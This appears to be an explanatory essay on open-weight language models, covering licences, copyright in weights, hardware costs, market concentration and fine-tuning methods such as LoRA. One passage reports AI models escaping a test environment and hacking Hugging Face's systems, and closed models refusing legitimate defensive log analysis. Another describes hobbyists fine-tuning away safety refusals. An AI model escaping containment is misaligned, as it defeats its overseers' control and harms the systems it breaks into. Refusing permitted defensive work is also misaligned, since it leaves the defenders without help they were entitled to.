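A law firm might want to summarise its clients' papers with a language model that runs on its own computers, so that the papers never leave the building. It needs permission from whoever holds the rights to the model, and a machine with enough memory. It may not care much how the developer trained the model.

### Four kinds of licence

The MIT licence is a few short paragraphs that let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 adds an explicit patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent, and requires people to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence limits what the material may be used for.

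Meta's Llama community licence looks much the same to a small business, but it has more conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. A start-up that passes this threshold after the release does not need permission for that model. All users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans activities such as the unlicensed practice of law or medicine. Under the Commission's guidelines, the user threshold alone would disqualify a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

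Behavioural-use licences, such as BLOOM's, have no user threshold but list forbidden purposes. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list on the next user. Gorwa and Veale (2023) found in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that only 0.54% of model pages on Hugging Face used a licence from OpenRAIL, the best-known family of these licences, in September 2022. Custom terms have since become common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% of models had a custom licence with rules on use. That group includes Llama's licence as well as the behavioural ones. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

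Hosting platforms sometimes enforce licence restrictions. Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. According to Gorwa and Veale, the platform's staff cited a clause against political use in the licence of one of the model's components. A takedown stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect copies that people already have.

OpenMDW is a newer permissive licence, written for models, that covers weights, code, data and documents together. It lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" and imposes no conditions on the model's output. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, released version 1.1 in May, and the chipmaker Nvidia adopted it for several model families. When Dolan (2026) submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf, in *For Approval*, he explained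 that academics trying to follow the Model Openness Framework had struggled to choose a licence for each part of a release. By August 2026, 12 groups of publishers had used OpenMDW for 48 groups of models, according to the licence's own website (*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, 2026).

| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Llama community licence | Behavioural-use licence | OpenMDW-1.1 |
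|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes, but the largest companies need Meta's permission | Usually | Yes |
| Forbidden purposes | None | Meta's policy | A list in the licence | None |
| Duties when passing it on | Keep the licence and notices; Apache also requires marking changes | Include the agreement and credit Llama | Impose the same restrictions | Keep the licence and notices |
| Approved by the Open Source Initiative | Yes | No | No | Submitted in August 2026 |

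The most disputed part of OpenMDW is a clause that ends all of a user's rights if the user sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model, unless the user was sued first. Apache's equivalent covers only patents. The difference matters because, as Gorwa and Veale had already pointed out about similar terms for Llama 2, few people hold patents, but a huge number could reasonably claim that a language model infringes their copyright. A newspaper that used such a model in its newsroom would lose the right to use it if it sued over its own articles. Much of the discussion in the Initiative's review was about this clause. Dolan answered that the Initiative had previously approved a licence with a comparable provision.

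OpenMDW doesn't require developers to disclose anything. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains, it defines the rights that come with whatever the publisher chooses to share, so a developer could use it to release only a file of weights. It also leaves users responsible for clearing other people's rights in the material, since no developer can give away what belongs to somebody else. Books3, for example, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence that the writers had never agreed to, until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

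### Does copyright protect weights?

All these licences assume that the developer owns something to license, which is uncertain for the weights. Copyright generally protects original works by human authors. People wrote Llama's training code, but a program calculated the value of each weight without anyone choosing it. American law doesn't protect a work merely because it was expensive to make, so the cost of training isn't grounds for protecting the weights.

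Developers can reply that the weights result from their choices of data, architecture and training order. They can also compare weights to a compiled program, which a machine produces but copyright protects because a person wrote the source code. The comparison is imperfect because other people wrote most of the text used to train a language model. European law separately protects databases that took substantial investment to compile, but it defines a database as a collection of items that people can look up individually, and weights hardly fit that definition.

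If copyright doesn't protect weights, restrictive licences lose much more of their force than permissive ones, which allowed nearly everything anyway. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama, which may give it a claim under contract law even without copyright. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it wouldn't bind someone who got the file from a friend. Other developers also ask people to accept terms before downloading their models. Models with this requirement made up about 3.6% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

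The uncertainty also affects models with no licence. Longpre and colleagues found no documented licence for 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in the years to 2022. Nobody has permission to use those weights, but permission is needed only if copyright protects them. The law firm would probably choose another model. OpenMDW avoids part of the problem by granting rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law at once, so users are covered whichever of these applies.

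### How terms get lost

If the law firm finds an application that uses a model with an Apache label, that label may not reflect the terms of everything that went into the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that 1,656 applications use. It has an Apache label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who shares an adapted version to do so under the same terms.

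Jewitt and colleagues measured how common this is by tracing 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They grouped the licences by the obligations they impose and checked whether the dataset's category was still present at the end of the chain. Permissive terms were still present in 95.1% of cases, but every category with stronger obligations was still present in fewer than 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, were present at the start of 15,678 chains and at the end of only 739 of them.

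Applications usually drop the AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, of the models they use. Only 4.2% of the links from models with such a licence to applications kept it. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a behavioural-use licence, which forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence did not keep StarCoder's. Someone who installs one of those applications may never learn of the restrictions.

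Not all of these losses are violations. An application's licence normally covers its own code, and an application that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face leaves the model under its original terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, tried to count actual conflicts. It accounted for the requirement in many AI licences that an application include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence. By that rule, 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications broke the model's licence. By the rules of the European Commission's licence-checking tool, which doesn't cover AI-specific terms, the figure was 3.2%.

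The audit also found that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts at this step by choosing a different licence for the application, which suggests that most of them come from inattention. Licence conflicts also arise when people adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that adapted models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they are based on, even where the original terms forbid it. Gemma's terms, for instance, require anyone who distributes an altered version to include a copy of the agreement.

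These studies are limited because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and outsiders cannot trace the data licences of the rest. Being sure that a model is legally reusable therefore depends partly on transparency, even for users with no other interest in the training data.

### The memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is

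M = N × b / 8,

where N is the number of weights and b the number of bits that store each one. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes. Users can round them to fewer bits, which is called quantisation and usually costs some accuracy. The last column below assumes Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

| Number of weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Hardware |
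|---|---|---|---|
| 406 million | 16 | 0.8 GB | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | Two H100 chips |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | One H100 chip |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Seven H100 chips |

While a model works on a text, it needs memory for its weights and for intermediate results from every token it has read. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, these results take up about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. If ten of the firm's lawyers each had the model read a 10,000-token document at the same time, the results would take up 33 GB, almost as much as the weights at 4 bits.

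Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. Longpre and colleagues mention Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. It therefore needs less computation for each token than a 70-billion-weight model that uses all its weights, but about 14 times as much memory if both store their weights at 4 bits each. This design suits a company with a data centre, which has plenty of memory and wants to serve many customers quickly, but it is of little help to someone with one chip.

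Most people download much smaller models than the ones in the headlines. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with no more than 406 million weights, although the average was 20.8 billion. A Chinese-language report on Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), puts models with under a billion weights at 83% of downloads where the size was known, and those with over 100 billion at 1%. Small models are often the right tool for jobs such as sorting or searching text, so these figures don't prove that people wanted bigger ones.

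### Prices and obstacles

The law firm could also pay someone else to run an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). GLM-5.2 also did better in one web design test, though that is weak evidence of how well it would summarise legal papers.

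Owning the hardware is rarely cheaper than paying such a price. A server with eight chips might rent for $16 an hour, or about $11,700 a month. At $4.40 per million tokens, and ignoring the smaller charge for text the model reads, the firm would have to generate about 2.7 billion tokens a month before the server became cheaper. That is roughly a thousand tokens every second. A hosting company can keep its chips that busy. Each time a chip reads the weights from memory, it can use them for dozens of conversations at once, so the company spreads the cost over many customers, while the firm's server would sit idle all night. The firm might still pay extra for its own machine to keep its data confidential.

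Surveys of developers indicate that the main difficulty with open models is running them. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, based on a survey run with Mozilla, covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models had one in production, meaning in a product or service that people use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models.

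Mozilla also published the obstacles that developers named:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Mozilla blames tools rather than budgets, because large companies are hardly more likely than small ones to put open models into production (57% against 53%), but much more likely to do so with closed models (73% against 54%). If money were the problem, large companies should do better with both. The inference is reasonable, but cost still comes first in Mozilla's own table, and large companies may have other reasons to prefer a closed model, such as wanting a supplier they can hold to a contract.

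### What a downloaded copy secures

An API customer depends on the operator, which can raise the price, change the model, add a filter or end the service. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users after they complained. A developer can't alter or remove a copy of the weights on a law firm's own server, so the firm can still run the same model in ten years, even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind about openness.

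The developer of an open-weight model also cannot refuse a particular request. Kostanyan's article for the World Economic Forum describes an incident in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models with hacking abilities escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the records of the attack, because their safety rules treated the work as hacking, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Kostanyan works for a company that develops open-weight models and naturally emphasises the defenders, but attackers can also take advantage of the developer's inability to refuse requests.

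Users of a hosted open-weight model get less protection, since the host can also change its prices or settings, and different hosts may run the same weights differently. In August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in the list price of an open model. But if the licence allows it, other companies can host the same weights for less, and users can switch to them. When the developer of a closed model raises its price, customers have to pay it or rebuild their product around a different model.

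A copy is permanent only in that the file doesn't change. The firm's right to use it can end, for instance under a lawsuit clause like the one in OpenMDW. The model's training data also stays the same, so after a few years it won't cover recent laws. Someone also has to keep the surrounding software secure and compatible with newer machines. Nearly a quarter of the developers in Mozilla's survey named this kind of upkeep as an obstacle.

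### Does openness leave power where it was?

The law firm can gain some independence from its suppliers by downloading a model. Widder, Whittaker and West doubt that such gains make the industry less concentrated, and they cite evidence about what people need besides the model.

Most developers train and run large models on Nvidia's chips, which they program through CUDA, Nvidia's own software. This makes it hard to switch to another manufacturer. Those who can't afford the chips rent them, usually from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The frameworks, the free software people use to build models, also came from large companies: PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google. Both are open source, but the companies benefit when others use their tools, because they can hire people who already know the tools and easily adopt what others build with them.

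Widder and colleagues use Mistral as an example of how a developer of open models can come to rely on a large technology company to reach customers. Mistral was Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models and had looked like an alternative to the American giants. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested in Mistral and offered its new flagship model, Mistral Large, through the Azure cloud service. Mistral did not publish that model's weights.

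Download figures are the strongest evidence on the other side. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads from Hugging Face before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The combined share of all companies fell from 69.2% to 37.0%, while that of unaffiliated individual users rose from 16.5% to 38.7%.

To measure concentration, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

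H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The concentration index H is 0.1 when ten developers each have a tenth of the downloads, and 1 when a single developer has them all. The index fell steeply up to 2024 but started to rise again in 2025, as two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together took 14% of recent downloads.

Chinese models became stronger still in 2026. Of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. American developers increasingly build on Chinese models. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of the year were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports. Fortune (2026) puts Google, with 418 million downloads for the year, and Meta, with 227 million,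 behind Alibaba.

### What downloads measure

Download counts are a weak measure of how much a model is used. One company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while another's software downloads the same model every time it starts. Longpre and colleagues mention a program that automatically downloads an old Meta model to test itself, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To reduce such distortions, they counted each user at most once a day for each model, ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads and, for most comparisons, counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. They still regard the result as a guide to trends, not an exact measure of market share.

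The answer also depends on who gets the credit when somebody downloads an adapted copy.

| How downloads are counted | China | United States | Unaffiliated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues: models from August 2024 to August 2025, by uploader | 17.1% | 15.8% | 33.8% |
| The Decoder: downloads in 2025, by the model's origin | 44.2% | 27.9% | 13.9% |

The periods differ a little, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the lower row credits downloads to the developers of the original models. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put China's share of downloads at 41%, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. In Longpre and colleagues' study, three groups that mostly compress or repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These groups are useful, but they don't decide what the models are like. Much of the apparent shift of power to individuals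 and volunteers therefore disappears when downloads are credited to the original developers. Longpre and colleagues still found a decline for Google, Meta and OpenAI when they counted this way.

That decline doesn't show that the three companies have become weaker. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of any large language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, so it could hardly have kept its share of downloads. It became one of the most powerful companies in the industry by selling access to closed models instead. Hugging Face's figures leave out this business because they cover only downloadable models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of all AI use but only 4% of revenue.

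A small share of revenue does not necessarily mean that open models have failed. If they are nearly as good as closed models and much cheaper, their users save money, which is what competition is supposed to achieve. But somebody has to pay to develop the next model. Alibaba can do so because it also runs a large cloud business. Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips, each published over 200 new models or versions in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. According to 华尔街见闻, many of these are optimised for the company's own chips and serve partly to demonstrate what the chips can do. These companies use free models to help sell other products, similar to what Widder and colleagues described for PyTorch.

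The download data show that openness has had some effect. Newcomers, most of them Chinese, have overtaken Google and Meta in open models within a few years, and customers have gained cheaper alternatives. Widder and colleagues' claim concerned only what openness achieves by itself, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with it. Power over open models has moved from some large companies to others, and Nvidia sells chips to many of them.

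### Public investment

*Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), a reply to Widder and colleagues by the European think tank Open Future, accepts most of their diagnosis. It agrees that independent developers often "cannot afford the 'freedom to run the code'" and that much of what looks like independent progress relies on the generosity of large companies. But it concludes that governments should supply the resources that openness does not provide. It proposes public computing infrastructure on which researchers could train open models, and data commons, which are shared collections with rules that protect contributors and require those who profit from the data to give something back.

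After a discussion with Widder and colleagues, the organisation repeated the proposal in *AI and the Commons* (2024). At the time, it could cite little beyond petitions and promises, such as French funding for an open "digital commons" for AI. The best example since then is Apertus, which the Swiss team trained on public supercomputers. It shows that a government can pay for an open model without relying on a technology company's cloud.

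Training is a single large expense, though, while the cost of running a model grows with the number of users. If a public body trained a model with a trillion weights and gave it away, a school would still need seven chips to run it, or a company to host it. Open Future's proposal could cover running costs too, if governments also ran models as a public service. Governments would have to buy chips whether they only trained models or ran them as well, and the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus uses Nvidia chips.

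## Extensibility: building on a released model and what it inherits

A schoolbook publisher in Paraguay might want a model that explains science to children in Guarani, which most of the country speaks but few language models handle well. Training one from scratch would cost far too much, so the publisher would adapt a base model that somebody else has already trained. Most ways of doing this need only the weights. But the base model's developer has already made decisions that would be hard for the publisher to reverse.

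### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

For full fine-tuning, the publisher would collect perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers in Guarani and train the released model on them, adjusting every weight. This takes much more memory than running the model, because the training program also keeps a record of recent adjustments to each weight. Fine-tuning all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 takes 1.2 TB of memory, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The result is another model of the same size, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-3 for a hundred different uses would have to store a hundred models of 350 GB each.

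Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as a cheaper method. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. LoRA leaves an original matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

Here B has as many rows as W but only r columns, where r is the rank. A has r rows and as many columns as W, and the constant α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B, and B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

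If B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (3, 1, 0), their product is a three-by-three table with the rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0). The six numbers in B and A determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of (3, 1, 0), so a rank-1 correction can take only a limited range of forms. A higher rank allows more varied corrections.

The saving is much greater for large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. At rank 4, with corrections to only some of the matrices, the file for each customised version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions would take up about 354 GB instead of 35 TB, because they share one copy of the base model. These small files, known as adapters,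 do not work without the model they were made for.

Whether LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning depends mainly on how much the model has to learn. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the American AI company Thinking Machines, found no difference between the two on small and medium-sized sets of example answers, provided that LoRA was applied to all the main weight matrices. With larger datasets, LoRA learned less efficiently once the adapter ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough to match full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to the small amount of information in a right-or-wrong reward, about one bit per answer. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million numbers to store them in.

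LoRA is weaker than full fine-tuning at teaching a model a large body of new material. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment on code and mathematics in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for training on example instructions but not for long training on raw text. One advantage of LoRA's limited capacity is that adapted models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so equal test scores don't mean that the models are equivalent.

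### Other ways to adapt a model

If the publisher had a large library of Guarani books, it could use continued pretraining, in which the model is trained further to predict the next token in ordinary text. This suits a new language or subject better than training on a few thousand sample answers, but it takes more text and computing power.

Merging requires no training. In the simplest form, a program averages each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in another. The publisher might merge a version fine-tuned on Guarani with one fine-tuned on school science. Both versions should come from the same base model, since otherwise the weights in a given position probably have unrelated functions.

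Quantisation makes a model fit on cheaper hardware but adds no new capabilities. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, using either the larger model's written answers or the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the written answers.

| Method | What the extender changes | What the extender needs from the developer |
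|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Final weights |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | Final weights |
| Continued pretraining | Usually all the weights | Weights; original data, code and checkpoints help |
| Merging | The weights, by combining models | Final weights of each model |
| Quantisation | The precision of the weights | Final weights |
| Distillation | A separate, smaller model | Answers, or preferably probabilities |

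All of these also require the architecture or working inference code, except distillation from written answers, which is technically possible even with a closed model. The licence or terms of service must also permit the work.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A closed model's developer can offer fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI launched one for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Customers needed no hardware of their own and could adapt models they could not otherwise obtain.

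| | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | One's own copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the training examples | OpenAI | Nobody else, if the extender uses its own machines |
| What the extender may change | Only certain models, by methods OpenAI offers | Any part of the model, within the licence |
| How long the result lasts | Until OpenAI retires the base model | As long as the extender keeps the file |
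| Sharing the result | Through OpenAI's service only | As a file, if the licence allows |

The Paraguayan publisher can no longer choose this service, because OpenAI is closing it in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. They can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027.

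In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money and computing power spent on a fine-tuned model had been wasted. Most of it has been, although OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Customers still have their training examples and can use them to fine-tune an open-weight model, but they will need to test the new model from the beginning because the same examples can have quite different effects on different base models.

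In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), researchers fine-tuned ten base models on each of ten datasets of 1,000 examples. Some models improved with almost every dataset, while others hardly improved at all.

### The vocabulary comes with the base model

A tokeniser is the part of a model that splits text into tokens, and its developer fixes its vocabulary before pretraining. If the vocabulary contains few Guarani words, the tokeniser has to break them into many short pieces. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured the effect by running 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages, through seven tokenisers. The premium for a language ℓ is

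P(ℓ) = N(ℓ) / N(English),

where N is the number of tokens that the same articles take up in each language.

Guarani text needed 2.39 times as many tokens as the same text in English with the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and 2.11 times as many with OpenAI's 2024 tokeniser. A lesson that takes 1,000 tokens in English would therefore take over 2,000 in Guarani, more than doubling both its cost under per-token pricing and the share of the model's context window it fills. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change this ratio, however good the publisher's examples are.

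Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, had a Guarani premium of only 1.61. Câmara suggests this is partly because Guarani spelling resembles Portuguese. Tucano's tokeniser failed on other scripts, replacing up to half of the text with a marker for unknown words. Câmara runs a Brazilian company that develops language models, and so has a commercial interest in showing that foreign models serve such languages badly. The text used for the count was also a legal declaration, which is not typical schoolbook prose. But the tokenisers are public, so anyone can repeat the count on a schoolbook.

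An extender with the weights can add Guarani words to the vocabulary, but then has to train new weights for each added token. Câmara cites researchers who reduced the premium for 12 languages with little digital text by adding vocabulary to finished models. Customers of a fine-tuning API depend on the provider to add vocabulary.

### How lasting are the effects of pretraining?

It is harder to tell how far a base model's knowledge and abilities limit what extenders can achieve. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train several base models from scratch on different data and then fine-tune them all.

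In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. For three of them, a fifth of the training text consisted of questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science. The fourth was pretrained without this material. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 4.8 million reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning. The models that had trained on such material early finished 19% ahead on the hardest tests. Fine-tuning the fourth model on more examples did not close the gap, and adding examples of mixed quality lowered mathematics scores by 5% on average.

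The experiment doesn't fully separate the timing of the reasoning data from its quantity. The earlier data came to 200 billion tokens, probably far more than the later examples contained. This may not matter much to people extending a released model, since few of them could supply 200 billion tokens at any stage.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) compared models that saw specialised text only during fine-tuning with models that also saw it during pretraining. They pretrained OLMo-style models on 200 billion tokens of general text, either alone or with a small share of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs mixed in. Each specialised dataset held about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant repeating it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised data until its performance on unseen text stopped improving.

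Mixing the data in early lowered the prediction error on unseen text in all three subjects, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Without early music data, a model needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same error on music. On proofs, a model with 1 billion weights and early exposure beat one with 3 billion that was trained on the subject only in fine-tuning. The models with early exposure also lost less of their general knowledge. Baek and colleagues work at DatologyAI, a company that sells help with preparing training data, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though the design of the experiment is sound.

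The early training data helped most on subjects least like ordinary web text. It therefore matters less when fine-tuning a model to be a politer English chatbot than when fine-tuning one to teach science in Guarani.

Some traces of pretraining also survive in the weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by examining the matrix that converts a model's internal numbers into scores for tokens. Groups of undesirable words that stood out in the base models still stood out after post-training. This suggests that post-training left the underlying associations largely unchanged, though it doesn't prove that the model will use those words.

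The order of the training data leaves traces in a model too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another by checking whether the probabilities it gives to certain texts are related to the order in which the suspected ancestor trained on them. For one Pythia checkpoint, the relationship was still clear after another 70,000 steps, which doubled its training. The probability of so strong a match arising by chance was about 2 in 10⁶⁶. A developer could use the test to show that someone had built on its model without permission.

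People who extend a released model can sometimes achieve a lot with very little data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The paper's explanation is that the base model could already reason, and the examples taught it to write its reasoning out. The paper also argues that post-training cannot bring out an ability that a model never acquired in pretraining.

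With enough data and computing power, extenders should be able to add abilities that a base model lacks, because continued pretraining uses the same process that gave the model its original abilities. The practical limit is the supply of both. A few thousand examples may be enough to make a model useful for teaching Guarani if it already reads the language fairly well. If its training data included very little Guarani, a publisher extending it may need more text in the language than anyone has digitised.

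Facts are particularly hard to add by fine-tuning. Câmara cites research which found that models learn new facts slowly this way and produce more false claims as they learn them. The publisher might do better to put the relevant textbook page into each prompt than to train the model on the textbook.

### What a fuller release adds

The Open Source Initiative is right that weights are the form people prefer to modify for most fine-tuning. Its argument is weaker for someone who wants to change a model deeply, as another experiment by Baek and colleagues shows. Their music dataset had only 30 million tokens, too few to repeat throughout pretraining, so they took a checkpoint saved after 180 billion tokens and trained it for the last 20 billion on a mixture with 1% music, which repeated the music about seven times. This worked better than mixing the music in from the start. With 3 million tokens,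 the same procedure repeated the data so often that the model memorised it instead of learning from it.

An extender who wanted to copy this method would need more than the final weights:

- **An earlier checkpoint.** Training programs usually make smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining. Restarting a finished model with large adjustments can damage what it knows, while an earlier checkpoint is still in the middle of learning.
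- **The general training data.** The other 99% of the mixture has to come from somewhere. People can substitute other web text, but then they can't be sure whether a change in the model came from the new subject or the new web text.
- **The training code.** It records the settings, such as how large each adjustment was at every point.
- **The optimiser state.** With Adam, a common training method, it holds two running averages for every weight, so it is at least as bulky as the model. An extender can usually manage without it by starting with very small adjustments while the program builds up new averages.

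Developers who have the original training data can also mix some of it back in during fine-tuning. In Baek and colleagues' tests, this slowed memorisation of the specialised text but didn't make up for the lack of early exposure to it.

Without that data, the publisher, like the makers of Tülu, couldn't show what its model was trained on before fine-tuning. As Islam and Zaman point out, documenting the later training can't replace documenting pretraining.

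### Repackagers and hobbyists

Many of the people who extend models repackage them without training them further. In their study of downloads, Longpre and colleagues found that one repackaging group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, while DeepSeek accounted for 9.6%. They compare such groups to cloud providers because both turn a developer's model into something other people can run.

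Models made with LoRA and similar methods also rose from 0.7% of downloads through 2022 to 8.8% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3%. These figures don't reliably show how often people fine-tune language models, because they include image models, for which thousands of hobbyists made small adapters that imitate a drawing style.

*Open AI in the Wild*, the study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, shows how hobbyists work together on language models. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and described how it was trained, but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared compressed copies. When someone tested how much accuracy a model lost through quantisation, others added their own results. Another member, tired of updates that broke existing set-ups, made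 a more stable version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home.

Nobody coordinated this work. It usually began when someone posted something useful but incomplete, and others complained about what was missing and then supplied it. Members also fine-tuned models to stop them refusing requests, for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. Safety training, which developers add late in training, seems much easier to undo than what a model learns in pretraining. Most members saw this as a benefit, though it equally benefits someone who wants help with a crime.

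### Is this free product development?

Widder and colleagues argue that companies use open AI to benefit from the free labour of outside contributors. Some people in the industry have said much the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the more people used Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". In a leaked memo, developers at Google recommended "letting open source work for us". Linåker and colleagues, who quote both, also describe users reporting faults and suggesting improvements to the developers of base models through GitHub, Discord and other sites. A company would otherwise have to pay testers to do some of this work.

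The members of r/LocalLLaMA knew about these motives and mostly didn't mind. One wrote that without Llama "we wouldn't have half as many interesting" projects. Members also described how they benefited. One who used models in therapy could keep patients' words on a private computer. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, not counting the price of the computer, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. Some members earned money by adapting models for businesses.

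This is good evidence that the exchange is voluntary and worthwhile for many people. It is weaker evidence that the exchange is fair, because a forum of enthusiasts will contain few of the people who tried open models and gave up. Volunteers can also enjoy work that a rich company should have paid for.

The free-labour argument fits some kinds of extension better than others. Volunteers on r/LocalLLaMA spent much of their time fixing faults, making compressed copies and getting new models to work with existing programs, all of which the developers could have done before release. The argument fits a Guarani science-teaching model less well, because no large company was likely to build one and the Paraguayan publisher and its readers would get most of the benefit.

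The company that released the base model also may not keep much of the benefit. Linåker and colleagues describe users as "nomadic", because they crowd around a new model and soon leave for the next. Programs such as llama.cpp run Meta's competitors' models as well as Meta's own. Llama attracted a huge amount of volunteer work, yet by 2026 Alibaba's models had overtaken Meta's in downloads. That work seems to have helped developers of open models in general more than Meta in particular.

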